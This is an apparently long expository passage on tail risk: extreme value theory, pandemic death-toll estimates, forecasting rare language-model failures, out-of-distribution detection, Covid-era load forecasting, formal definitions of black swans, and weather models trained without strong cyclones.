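Donnelly and Embrechts argue that blaming the financial crisis on mathematics is unjustified. They agree that the Gaussian copula was too simple, but say many academics and practitioners had exposed its flaws beforehand. Benoit Mandelbrot had described fat tails in market prices in 1963. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 1992 that banks selling mortgages were ignoring correlation and the possibility that prices would fall. In *Multivariate Extremes, Geometry & the Financial Crisis*, Embrechts lists among the warnings a 2001 response he and colleagues wrote to proposed banking rules.

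The copula calculation partly supports this defence. Doubling the default rate makes losses in the senior tranche about 170 times as likely, even if the shape of the tails stays the same. A better formula would not have protected a bank that used default rates from a period of careful lending. In Insurance News' *Actuaries slam mortgage risk models*, David Ingram of the insurance broker Willis Re similarly called the crisis "a one-in-one event" rather than a rare one, because lenders had tried these mortgages once and they had failed.

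But the defence doesn't excuse the people who chose the models. If experts already knew about the flaws, firms had less reason to rely on normal curves, and the crisis is harder to call a black swan for everyone involved. Taleb also objects to more than the Gaussian copula. He accepts that power laws describe extreme losses better than normal curves do, but argues that a bank still can't calculate its risk reliably, because small errors in α cause very large errors in the expected losses.

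## Estimating events larger than any on record

Builders of sea dykes need to know how high floods much rarer than any on record would be. In the Netherlands, they have estimated this with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory is the main statistical reply to the fourth premise, that nobody can reliably supply missing extremes by extending a curve. Statisticians fit a curve only to the largest observations, relying on theorems that limit the shapes it can have.

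### Yearly maxima

The older method keeps only the highest reading from each year. If a single reading has probability F(x) of being no higher than x, the highest of n independent readings has probability F(x)ⁿ of being no higher than x. This maximum drifts upwards as n grows, so mathematicians shift and rescale it to see whether its distribution settles down. For example, suppose a reading exceeds x with probability e^(−x). After subtracting ln n from the maximum, the probability that it is no higher than x is

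(1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ

which approaches exp(−e^(−x)) as n grows.

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett showed in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko proved more fully in 1943, that if rescaled maxima settle down at all, they always settle into the same family of curves. The highest reading of a century is also the highest of 100 yearly maxima, so taking maxima again must leave the type of curve unchanged. Only the *generalised extreme value distribution* has this property. Under it, the probability that a year's maximum is no higher than x is

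G(x) = exp(−[1 + ξ(x−μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

or exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/σ)) when ξ is 0. The location μ says roughly where the maxima lie, and the scale σ says how widely they spread.

The *shape parameter* ξ (the Greek letter xi) determines what happens beyond the data:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail exponent α = 1/ξ. The variance therefore becomes infinite at ξ = 0.5 and the mean at ξ = 1.
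- If ξ is 0, the tail eventually falls faster than any power law. The normal curve is in this group. So is the log-normal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a normal curve.
- If ξ is negative, there is a highest possible value, μ − σ/ξ.

Engineers usually want a *return level*. The 1,000-year level is the height that a year's maximum has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding. Such events don't arrive on schedule. A building that stands for 50 years has about a 5 per cent chance of meeting at least one, and a period of 1,000 years has about a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Setting G(x) equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives the T-year level:

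x = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1]

With a location of 100 and a scale of 10, the levels are:

| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 120 | 137 | 150 | 160 |
| 0 | 123 | 146 | 169 | 192 |
| 0.3 | 132 | 199 | 331 | 595 |

The 10-year levels are close together, but a wall built to the 1,000-year level calculated with ξ = 0 would be about half as high as needed if ξ were 0.3. If ξ were −0.1, no flood could exceed 200.

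Fifty years of data are hardly enough to determine which row applies. The usual estimate of ξ from 50 yearly maxima has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of about 0.1, and halving that would take 200 years of data. If the estimate is 0.1, the 1,000-year level comes out at about 200, but the 95 per cent range for ξ runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so the record is compatible with every row of the table.

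### Values over a threshold

Yearly maxima waste information. A year with three great storms contributes only one of them, while a calm year contributes a maximum that was hardly extreme. The second method therefore keeps every value above a high threshold u. A theorem from the 1970s, due to James Pickands, August Balkema and Laurens de Haan, shows that for most common distributions the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold follow the *generalised Pareto distribution*. The probability that an excess is larger than y is approximately

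(1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

or e^(−y/β) when ξ is 0. The scale β depends on the threshold, but ξ is the same as for the yearly maxima.

With k values above the threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1+ξ)/√k. Three storms a year for 50 years give 150 values and a standard error of about 0.08 when ξ is near 0. But one storm can produce high readings on several days, so analysts must count only the highest reading from each storm.

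The threshold is hard to choose because a high one leaves few values, while a low one includes ordinary events to which the theorem doesn't apply. Analysts often plot the average excess against the threshold and look for the point where the graph becomes a straight line. If that line slopes upward, ξ is positive.

### Deaths in pandemics

Taleb uses extreme value theory himself. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied the threshold method to 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to Covid-19. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million, and the Black Death accounts for about 39 per cent of all deaths. With a threshold of 200,000 deaths, which 25 of the epidemics reached, they estimated ξ at 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52. Taken literally, this estimate implies an infinite average death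 toll.

No epidemic can kill more people than exist, so they set an upper limit H of 7.7 billion. They then replaced each death toll y with

z = L − H × ln((H−y)/(H−L))

where L is the lower limit. This hardly changes the figures on record. The Black Death's 137.5 million becomes about 138.7 million. But z grows without limit as y approaches H, so they could fit an unbounded curve to z and convert the result back. They call the resulting average a "shadow mean", because it includes disasters too rare to have appeared in the data.

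Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the record. That comparison seems to mix two different averages. Their formula gives about 57 million with the scale parameter β they report for epidemics above the threshold, and it gives 20.1 million only with a smaller β meant for the whole range. If the comparison does mix the two, they understated how far the historical average is too low.

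They also tested how far ξ depends on doubtful figures, since ancient death tolls are often little more than guesses. They changed every figure at random by up to 20 per cent, 10,000 times, and in another test dropped between one and seven epidemics. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1. These tests don't address the choice of curve. The study also used the April 2020 count of 133,500 deaths for Covid-19, which was below the threshold. The official count later passed seven million.

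Corral (2020) objected in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fits the same 72 epidemics equally well. He simulated 72 log-normal values, and they produced graphs much like those Cirillo and Taleb had used as evidence of a power law. His estimate of the tail exponent also rose as he raised the death-toll threshold, which should not happen with a true power law. He found that a power law adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths.

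Corral is right that the data don't establish an infinite mean, and even Cirillo and Taleb's standard error leaves room for a ξ below 1. But the choice between their curves matters less than the dispute suggests. Under Cirillo and Taleb's curve, which has a theoretical ξ of 1.62, an epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people has about a 1 in 260 chance of killing a billion, seven times the largest toll on record. Under Corral's, which has a theoretical ξ of 0, the chance is about 1 in 400. His curve also implies an average of about 14 million deaths when the toll is capped at a world population of 7.7 billion, nearly three times the average in the record. Both calculations assume that epidemics from the age of Justinian are a fair guide to future ones, despite vaccines, antibiotics and air travel.

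### Rare failures of language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, raise a similar problem. Developers may test a model on a few thousand requests before millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to predict failures at the larger scale from tests that produced none.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it refuses today may still have a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer each time someone sends it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

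Jones and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. Estimate the probability p that each test request produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of requests expected in real use.

The straight line corresponds to ξ = 0. Suppose one request in 100 scores above −3 and one in 1,000 scores above −2.5. These scores correspond to failure probabilities of about two in a billion and five in a million, so the test would almost certainly show no failures. On the line, the score rises by 0.5 each time requests become ten times rarer, so one request in 100,000 should score above −1.5, a failure probability of about 1 per cent.

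The researchers tested this on computer-written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 requests for each substance. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

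Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is much smaller than the chance of any harmful answer. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts extended to at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, while a popular chatbot may receive billions of requests.

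Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a more serious problem with real users' requests. For prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability, across prompts, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven language models they tried. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

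They trace such errors partly to tails that aren't straight and partly to rare kinds of request. If one request in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of containing none, while a million requests from users would include about 100. The line then describes only the safer kinds. To correct this, Schwarzer and Niekum retrain the language model until its worst scores follow a straight line. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Both used artificial tasks, one a game in which the model had to keep a password secret and the other a grid with hidden traps.

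### Dragon kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist who studies financial crises, argues that many of the largest events have a different origin from smaller ones. He calls them *dragon kings*. "King" refers to their size, which far exceeds the rest as a king's wealth exceeds his subjects', and "dragon" refers to their different origin. For example, putting out every small forest fire lets dead wood build up until one fire becomes too large to control. A curve fitted to the small fires would underestimate the large one.

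If one mechanism produces all events and they follow one power law, a large event starts in the same way as a small one, with no special warning. A dragon king may have warning signs because the process that makes it so large takes time to build up. Systems close to a tipping point often recover more slowly from small disturbances and fluctuate more widely. Sornette therefore thinks many supposed black swans are predictable to some degree.

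The statistical test checks whether the largest events are too large to fit the power law. With tail exponent α, the largest value in a sample is more than r times the second largest with probability r^(−α). The crash of October 1987 was 1.66 times as large as the next-worst daily fall, in 1929. With α = 3, a ratio at least that large has a probability of about 22 per cent, so the 1987 crash isn't an outlier by this measure. Sornette instead studies drawdowns, which are unbroken runs of falling prices. He and his colleagues report outliers among drawdowns and among radiation releases from nuclear accidents.

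Fuller versions of the test take logarithms, which turns a power law into an exponential distribution, then test the largest value, the second largest, and so on until one fits. Two dragon kings can mask each other, just as two bad pressure readings can. A positive result shows that the curve doesn't fit, but not that a different mechanism was at work. Researchers have to identify any such mechanism separately.

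Predictions have worked best where researchers understood the mechanism and could measure it continuously. In 2013, physicists working with a pair of chaotic electronic circuits detected the largest bursts before they developed and prevented them with tiny corrections. Markets are much harder. Sornette's method for them fits a price p that rises ever faster, with ever quicker oscillations, towards a critical time t_c:

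ln p = A + B(t_c−t)^m + C(t_c−t)^m × cos(ω ln(t_c−t) − φ)

This curve has seven adjustable numbers, so quite different values of t_c can fit the same prices almost equally well.

The published forecasts have a mixed record. In July 2009, Sornette's group announced that the rise in Chinese shares would probably end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August, only eight days after that window, and then lost more than 20 per cent within a month. In 2002, however, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou had forecast a severe fall in American shares from early 2003 into 2004, and the S&P 500 rose by about 26 per cent in 2003. His group later sealed some forecasts in advance so that nobody could select the successes afterwards. This was the right kind of test, but it included too few forecasts to distinguish skill from luck, especially as markets often fall without any bubble.

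### Generating extremes that nobody has seen

An extreme value curve gives a height or a death toll, but a city planner also wants to know where the rain would fall. Researchers have begun to produce scenarios with this detail using generative models, which create new examples resembling their training data. *Generating scenarios for extreme events, without extreme data* (Chu, 2026) describes a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that can generate storms worse than any it was trained on.

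In *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, Chang and Sapsis (2025) train a neural network on examples in the usual way but add a penalty whenever its output has the wrong distribution of extremes. To calculate the penalty, they sort the generated and target values, pair them in order and average the differences, with most emphasis on the tail. A network that never produces extreme values gets a large penalty even if it matches every training example.

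They tested this on daily rainfall over the mainland United States from 1999 to 2023, training a network to turn coarse maps into detailed ones using examples from only the first half-year. An ordinary network trained on the same half-year missed the heaviest rainfall of the 25 years almost entirely, while theirs closely reproduced how often it occurred. But they calculated the target distribution from all 25 years, so the training included the size and frequency of the extremes, though not maps of them.

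The method raised the typical error of the rainfall maps by 8 per cent, and by about 10 per cent on the wettest days. In one of the three cases Chang and Sapsis illustrate, the network produced an extreme storm on a day that didn't have one. A simpler experiment had a single hidden peak, 2.86 units from the centre of the map. Twenty networks with the same training but different random starting points scattered the peak widely, with a standard deviation of 3.99 units. Chang and Sapsis conclude that their method produces plausible candidates for extreme events but does not identify where, when or why one will occur.

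They also tried a heavier tail than the one in the data, and the network produced heavier rain. They stress that this doesn't show such rain will fall. The method can therefore turn an assumed ξ into maps, but ξ itself has to come from another source.

Other groups try to estimate such extremes from simulated weather. Berkeley Lab's *using machine learning based weather model emulators to quantify weather extremes* presents estimates of once-in-100,000-year rainfall, made by fitting extreme value curves to large numbers of simulated years. With 10,000 simulated years in place of 50 real ones, the standard error of ξ would fall from about 0.1 to 0.007. That removes most of the error due to chance but none of the error in the simulation, so the estimate may be precise but wrong. Saha and Ravela (2026), in *Learning Synthetic Extratropical Cyclone Models for Climate Extreme Risk Assessments*,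 claim to estimate storm risks "well beyond the training data". Testing that claim requires storms excluded from the training data. Bouchet, Abbot and colleagues (2026), in *Rare event simulations, emulators, machine learning, and Bayesian GEV estimation*, combine climate simulations with historical observations so that each can partly correct the other.

### Assumptions that no fit can check

An analyst can test whether a curve fits the values on record, but the test gives little evidence about larger values. The theorems describe a limit, as the number of readings or the threshold becomes very large, and don't provide a way to measure how close a given record is to that limit. A log-normal quantity has a theoretical ξ of 0, but a sample of 72 values can look like a power law with an infinite mean, as the pandemic data show.

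The data also can't show a distant upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb knew that deaths can't exceed the world's population, but their 72 figures showed no sign of that limit. For death tolls up to that of the Black Death, a curve with a limit of 7.7 billion is practically identical to a curve with none. For floods or earthquakes, the limit depends on the physical system, and leaving it out can make the estimated risk far too high.

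A missing mechanism has the opposite effect. Suppose a type of storm that strikes on average once in 10,000 years is much worse than all others. A 50-year record has a 99.5 per cent chance of containing none, and the curve could fit that record perfectly. Records of the same length from neighbouring places may help, but only if the same type of storm can strike there.

Finally, every return level is based on the assumption that the future will resemble the period on record. In the example with ξ = 0, raising the location from 100 to 110 turns the 1,000-year level of 169 into roughly a 370-year level. Analysts can allow for a trend that has already appeared by letting μ change with time, but they still have to decide whether the trend will continue, which the recorded maxima can't show.

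## Why trained models miss what their data lack

Statisticians fit an extreme value curve only to the largest observations, but developers usually train a neural network on all of them. They adjust the network to minimize its average error, which makes it accurate on common cases but gives rare ones almost no weight. This is the main reason to accept the fifth premise, that a model fitted to an ordinary record errs on events outside that record without any sign of the error.

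### Average error

Training uses a *loss function*, a formula that scores how wrong each output is. For n examples, the training program tries to minimise

(1/n) × (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ)

where L₁ is the loss on the first example, and so on. The program works out which small change to each of the network's numbers would lower this average, makes those changes and repeats the process many times.

If an event has probability ε and the loss on it never exceeds M, it adds at most ε × M to the expected loss. A one-in-a-million event with 100 times the ordinary loss therefore adds only 0.01 per cent of the average loss. Getting that event exactly right would lower the average less than cutting the loss on ordinary outputs by 0.02 per cent.

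Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski (2025) prove a more general version in *Resilient Radio Access Networks*, a study of how mobile phone networks might cope with unforeseen disasters. Their proof assumes only that the average loss is finite, not that losses have a maximum. It shows that as an event's probability approaches zero, so does its contribution to the average loss. They conclude that minimising average loss will not prepare a system for extremely rare events, whatever loss function its designers choose.

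That is slightly overstated, because their proof keeps the loss on the event fixed while its probability shrinks. In fat-tailed distributions, rarer events are also worse. In a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 3, the largest one-millionth of values contribute only 0.01 per cent of the mean, but with an exponent of 1.125 they contribute about 22 per cent. A loss function that measured the actual harm from errors could therefore give extreme events a lot of weight.

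A trained model can learn only from events in its data. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each example, there is a 37 per cent chance that a million independent examples won't include it. Real examples are rarely independent. Eight years of half-hourly readings come to about 140,000 examples, but they cover only eight winters.

If the event is still in the data after filtering, developers can give it more weight in the average. Matthiesen and colleagues accept that this works for rare events that developers can identify in the training data. But it is risky with a single example, because a copying error would get the same extra weight as a real disaster.

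### How the forecasts go wrong

A model can fail to forecast extremes even when its data contain plenty of them. Many forecasting models minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. Imagine that, under certain conditions, a river rises 1 metre nine times in ten and 11 metres one time in ten. A forecast of 2 metres has an average squared error of

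0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9

compared with 10 for a forecast of 1 metre and 90 for a forecast of 11 metres. The best forecast by this measure is a rise that never happens, and it gives no warning of the flood. A model that forecasts a probability for each outcome avoids this problem, provided its data include enough floods to estimate the probabilities.

Training hardly restricts a model's output outside the range of its data. The curves y = x and y = x + 0.01x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) agree exactly when x is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and they never differ by more than 0.01 in between, so slightly noisy data in that range couldn't show which curve was right. When x is 10, the first curve gives 10 and the second gives 60.4.

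A model's output for inputs far from its training data depends mostly on the type of model. A random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, can never forecast a value above the largest in its training data. A common kind of neural network consists of many straight-line pieces, so its output continues in a straight line once the input is far enough from the data. Either forecast might be correct, but the training data give no reason to expect that.

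The model's confidence may not reveal the problem. A simple model might tell cats from dogs by weight, giving an animal of w kilograms a probability of 1/(1+e^(8−w)) of being a dog. A 12-kilogram animal gets a probability of 98 per cent, and a 500-kilogram horse gets one that a computer rounds to exactly 1. The formula only measures how far an animal's weight is from the 8-kilogram boundary between cats and dogs, and it has no output for "neither".

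Average test scores can hide these failures. If one case in 1,000 is an emergency, a model that gets every ordinary case right and every emergency wrong scores 99.9 per cent. A model that gets 1 per cent of each kind wrong scores only 99 per cent, although most people would rather rely on it in an emergency.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One possible safeguard is an *out-of-distribution detector*, which flags inputs unlike the training data so that a person can take over. Many detectors use the trained model itself. Some flag an input if the model's output is uncertain. Others compare the input's *features*, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, with those of the training examples and flag the input if the two are far apart.

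Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither approach establishes whether an input came from a different distribution. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a feature-based detector would flag pictures of dogs. The detector had a 53.7% chance of rating a random dog picture as stranger than a random familiar one, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had learned to separate cats from vehicles, which doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs.

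A network's uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether an input is unlike its training data. A network trained on pictures of cats but not dogs can be uncertain about a blurred picture of a cat, and it may confidently label a dog as a cat.

Li and colleagues also tested larger networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained one detector on the features of both the familiar and the unfamiliar pictures, an advantage it would not have in practice. It still couldn't reliably separate the two in the harder tests, so the networks' features lacked some of the necessary information. Using only the most informative features improved another detector's scores by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one kind of unfamiliar picture were worse for other kinds, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.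 Li and colleagues report that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers did not solve the underlying problem.

Detectors can still catch many unfamiliar inputs. According to *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), methods that learn to remove noise from data are particularly effective. But the paper also cites a 2019 finding that some generative models assign higher probability to unfamiliar data than to their training data. Mathematicians have since proved that no general method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input without some assumptions about the data.

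Test results can make detectors look more reliable than they are. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) points out that researchers commonly choose the familiar and unfamiliar data before the test, so a good score mainly shows that a detector catches the kinds of outlier they chose. Detecting unfamiliar inputs also differs from detecting mistakes, since a model can be right about a strange picture and wrong about an ordinary one. According to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods designed to find unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at finding a model's errors.

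Rarity makes detection harder still. If one input in 100,000 is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of familiar ones will raise about 1,050 false alarms for every correct one. The people checking the alarms would probably soon ignore them.

Matthiesen and colleagues point out that a disaster can produce readings that overlap with normal ones, because a system's sensors can distinguish far fewer conditions than exist. A phone network might record the same drop in traffic on a public holiday as after a flood, and no detector could distinguish the two using traffic alone.

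### Forecasting in 2020

When governments imposed Covid-19 lockdowns in 2020, many forecasting models faced behaviour that their training data lacked. Mike West, a statistician at Duke University who was then working with two large consumer companies, says in *A Conversation with Mike West* (Lopes and Ascolani, 2025) that models built wholly on past data had "limited, if any, validity" for decisions over the following months. Labour, supply chains and shoppers' habits had all changed at once, which disrupted forecasts for products as specific as one brand and size of jeans. West doesn't say how large the errors were, and his account may reflect his long-standing support for models that people can adjust by hand.

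*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tests a standard model trained on French electricity demand from 2012 to August 2019. The model's average error rose from 1.39 per cent before the lockdown to 4.83 per cent in the first month of lockdown. The model used the previous day's demand as an input, so it received data on the fall in demand almost immediately. But it had also learned how demand usually changes from one day to the next, including a rise on Mondays. Under lockdown, demand on every day was much like a Saturday's, and the model kept overestimating it.

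The researchers then tried several ways to adapt the model. They used a *Kalman filter*, which corrects a model's numbers after each new observation, and set it to make much larger corrections when the lockdown began. They also tried fine-tuning, which repeatedly retrains the existing model on the latest data. Another version used the changes already seen in Italy, where lockdown had started a week earlier.

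| Model | Error before lockdown (%) | 16 March–15 April (%) | 16 April–7 June (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Kalman filter with larger corrections | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Adjusted using Italian data | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Weighted combination of models | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

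The Italian data helped most over the first two days, when they cut the typical error from 3,005 megawatts to 1,984. Italian demand then recovered faster than French demand, so the same adjustment made later forecasts worse than no adjustment. The Saturday model was poor on its own but useful in the combination, because it forecast too little when the others forecast too much. The models used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so all these errors are probably lower than a company's would have been at the time.

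Forecast errors elsewhere varied. *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021) found that the Italian grid operator's average error was about four times its normal level. In California, the operator's forecasts were 5.39 per cent too high in April 2020, compared with 1.28 per cent a year earlier, according to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). Germany's were 2.49 per cent too high, a smaller error than in April 2019, when they were 3.51 per cent too low. *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) concludes that American errors stayed "within a tolerable range" and shrank in most markets after May.

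Updating a model with new observations didn't always help. In *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021), a random forest had an error of 8.20 per cent both before and after such an update. Adding data on people's movements, however, improved accuracy by nearly 25 to 40 per cent. Lockdown dates weren't enough either. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) reports a test of a model given those dates after the fact, but in France a version without them still had the lowest average error.

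The French forecasters could recover because they saw their errors within a day and the lockdown lasted for weeks. When an event does all its damage in an hour, forecasters have no time to retrain their models.

### Formal definitions of a black swan

Researchers have also tried to define black swans mathematically for learning agents, programs that choose actions to earn rewards. An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and the policy's *value* is the average total reward it earns. An agent with a faulty model of the world will miscalculate its policies' values.

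For example, a route-planning program might choose between a mountain road that earns $10 a trip and a valley road that earns $5. On one mountain trip in 1,000, an avalanche costs $20,000, but the program's model treats avalanches as impossible. It values the mountain road at $10 a trip, although the road actually loses an average of $10 a trip.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, a paper arguing that AI systems should improve through exposure to shocks, distinguish two gaps. The difference between the mountain road's believed and actual value is $20. Their definition of a black swan uses the other gap, between the actual value of the best policy and the actual value of the policy that the agent considers best. Here that is 5 − (−10), or $15. They prove that this gap is at least

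c − (δ + ε)

where c is the error in the value of the chosen policy, δ is how much better that policy looks than the truly best one, and ε is the error in the value of the best one. In the example, this gives 20 − (5 + 0), which is again $15.

This definition measures the cost of a bad choice rather than surprise. If the valley road lost $20 a trip, the mountain road would be the best choice despite the avalanches. The gap would be zero, so the first avalanche would not count as a black swan, even though the program's model had ruled it out. A program that badly misjudged everyday traffic could also have a large gap without any rare event.

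Jin and Lee claim that such failures are inevitable in complex systems. But the theorem they cite shows only that, in any environment with at least three possible states and two steps, *some* misperception would lead to a disastrous policy. It doesn't show that every agent has such a misperception.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, give a definition closer to Taleb's. They define a black swan as a combination of a situation and an action that satisfies two conditions:

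- It has a small but real probability that people perceive as zero.
- Its actual reward is far worse than people perceive it to be.

Neither condition requires the world to change. Lee and colleagues distinguish the real world, the world as people perceive it and the estimate they make from what they perceive. As data accumulate, the estimate approaches the perceived world, but they prove that, under certain conditions, a gap between the perceived and real worlds remains. If drivers always recorded avalanches as ordinary road closures, a million more reports wouldn't raise the program's estimate of avalanche risk above zero. Dismissing outliers can cause this kind of failure, since collecting more data doesn't help if people keep discarding the same readings.

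Their main real-world example is less convincing. They argue that the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed within 72 hours in 2008 because investors' perception changed while the bank's capacity to bear losses did not. But a bank depends on its lenders' confidence, so a change in their perception changes the bank's actual situation. Their insurance example shows the opposite mistake, since people who pay $15 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000 are giving a rare loss *too much* weight. People can make either mistake, but the theory doesn't determine which one they will make about a particular risk.

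### Does broader training solve the problem?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described rare events as a major weakness of the models of the time. It gave the example of a self-driving car, which has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or partly hidden but should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. The paper reported that even petabytes of driving data had not made models reliable in such cases, and that image detectors still couldn't reliably flag random noise as unusual. It recommended harder tests and more unusual training data, including simulations.

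Developers now train many models on much broader data. If one picture in a million shows a stop sign on a shirt, a billion pictures will contain about 1,000 of them. Those pictures still make up the same tiny share of the average loss, but a large network may learn them without becoming worse at anything else. The result about average loss shows only that training gives rare events little weight. A model can still handle rare events well if patterns it learned from common cases also apply to them.

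Broader data can also include events that are new in one place but have already happened in another. Italian data, for example, covered lockdown when it was still new to France. Matthiesen and colleagues acknowledge that large language models handle unfamiliar cases better than their theory can explain, and might cope with many kinds of disaster. They doubt that these models have enough common sense for the most extreme ones, but they cite works from 2021 and 2024 to support this. Scores on tests of unfamiliar tasks rose sharply in 2026, so the failures in those older works are poor evidence about current models.

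Broad training hasn't always been enough, however. *OODBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 86.7 per cent on familiar images but only 74.9 and 58.9 per cent on two sets of unfamiliar ones. Judging from the other reported scores, the questions were yes-or-no with both answers equally common, so guessing would score 50 per cent. When Google's Gemini reasoned step by step, its accuracy rose from 57 to 69 per cent on the harder set but fell from 77 to 69 per cent on the easier one. Newer models may do much better.

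A model that scores very high on unfamiliar tasks may still be unsafe to rely on in a rare disaster. A test puzzle is obviously new, but in a disaster the hard part may be noticing that the usual rules no longer apply. Many tests also count every task equally, so their scores don't reflect how much harm each mistake would do. A system that handles 10,000 unfamiliar cases a year and gets 99.9 per cent of them right will still make about ten mistakes, which may be excellent if they are all minor but not if one of them could be a disaster.

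Testing for very low failure rates is usually impractical. Under the rule of three, a tester needs about three million cases without a failure to rule out a rate above one in a million. Those cases would also have to resemble the ones the model will be used on, which is hard to arrange for events that nobody has thought of.

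## Weather forecasting as a test

Researchers can't test a model on disasters that nobody has thought of, but they can hide known extremes from it during training and then see how well it forecasts them. Weather is probably the best field for this experiment. Meteorologists have detailed global data from 1979 onwards, and they learn within days whether a forecast was right. They can also compare the results with those of physics-based models, which they have been improving for decades. In recent years, data-driven models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast have matched or beaten the best physics-based models on average accuracy while running thousands of times faster.

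Most data-driven models also depend on physics, however, so the comparison isn't purely between the two approaches. They learn from ERA5, a *reanalysis* of past weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces it by using a physics-based model to combine old observations into a complete picture of the atmosphere. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that data-driven models usually take their starting conditions from physics-based systems too, so they would get worse if nobody maintained those systems.

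### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun and colleagues ran the clearest test of the fifth premise by training FourCastNet with and without strong tropical cyclones. They made five training sets from the ERA5 data and trained five copies of the model on each. They identified strong cyclones by sea-level air pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which corresponds roughly to a Category 3 storm in ERA5.

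| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of the strongest cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the samples, none with a strong cyclone | About the same as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter | Much too weak |
| None in the western Pacific | Samples below 988 hPa in that ocean only | Much better in that ocean than with no strong cyclones at all |
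| None in the North Atlantic | Samples below 988 hPa in that ocean only | Much better in that ocean than with no strong cyclones at all |

The test storms were the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours. Sun and colleagues call these Category 5, although ERA5 is too coarse to show such storms at full strength and more than 20 real storms reached that category. They ran each copy of the model from 51 slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

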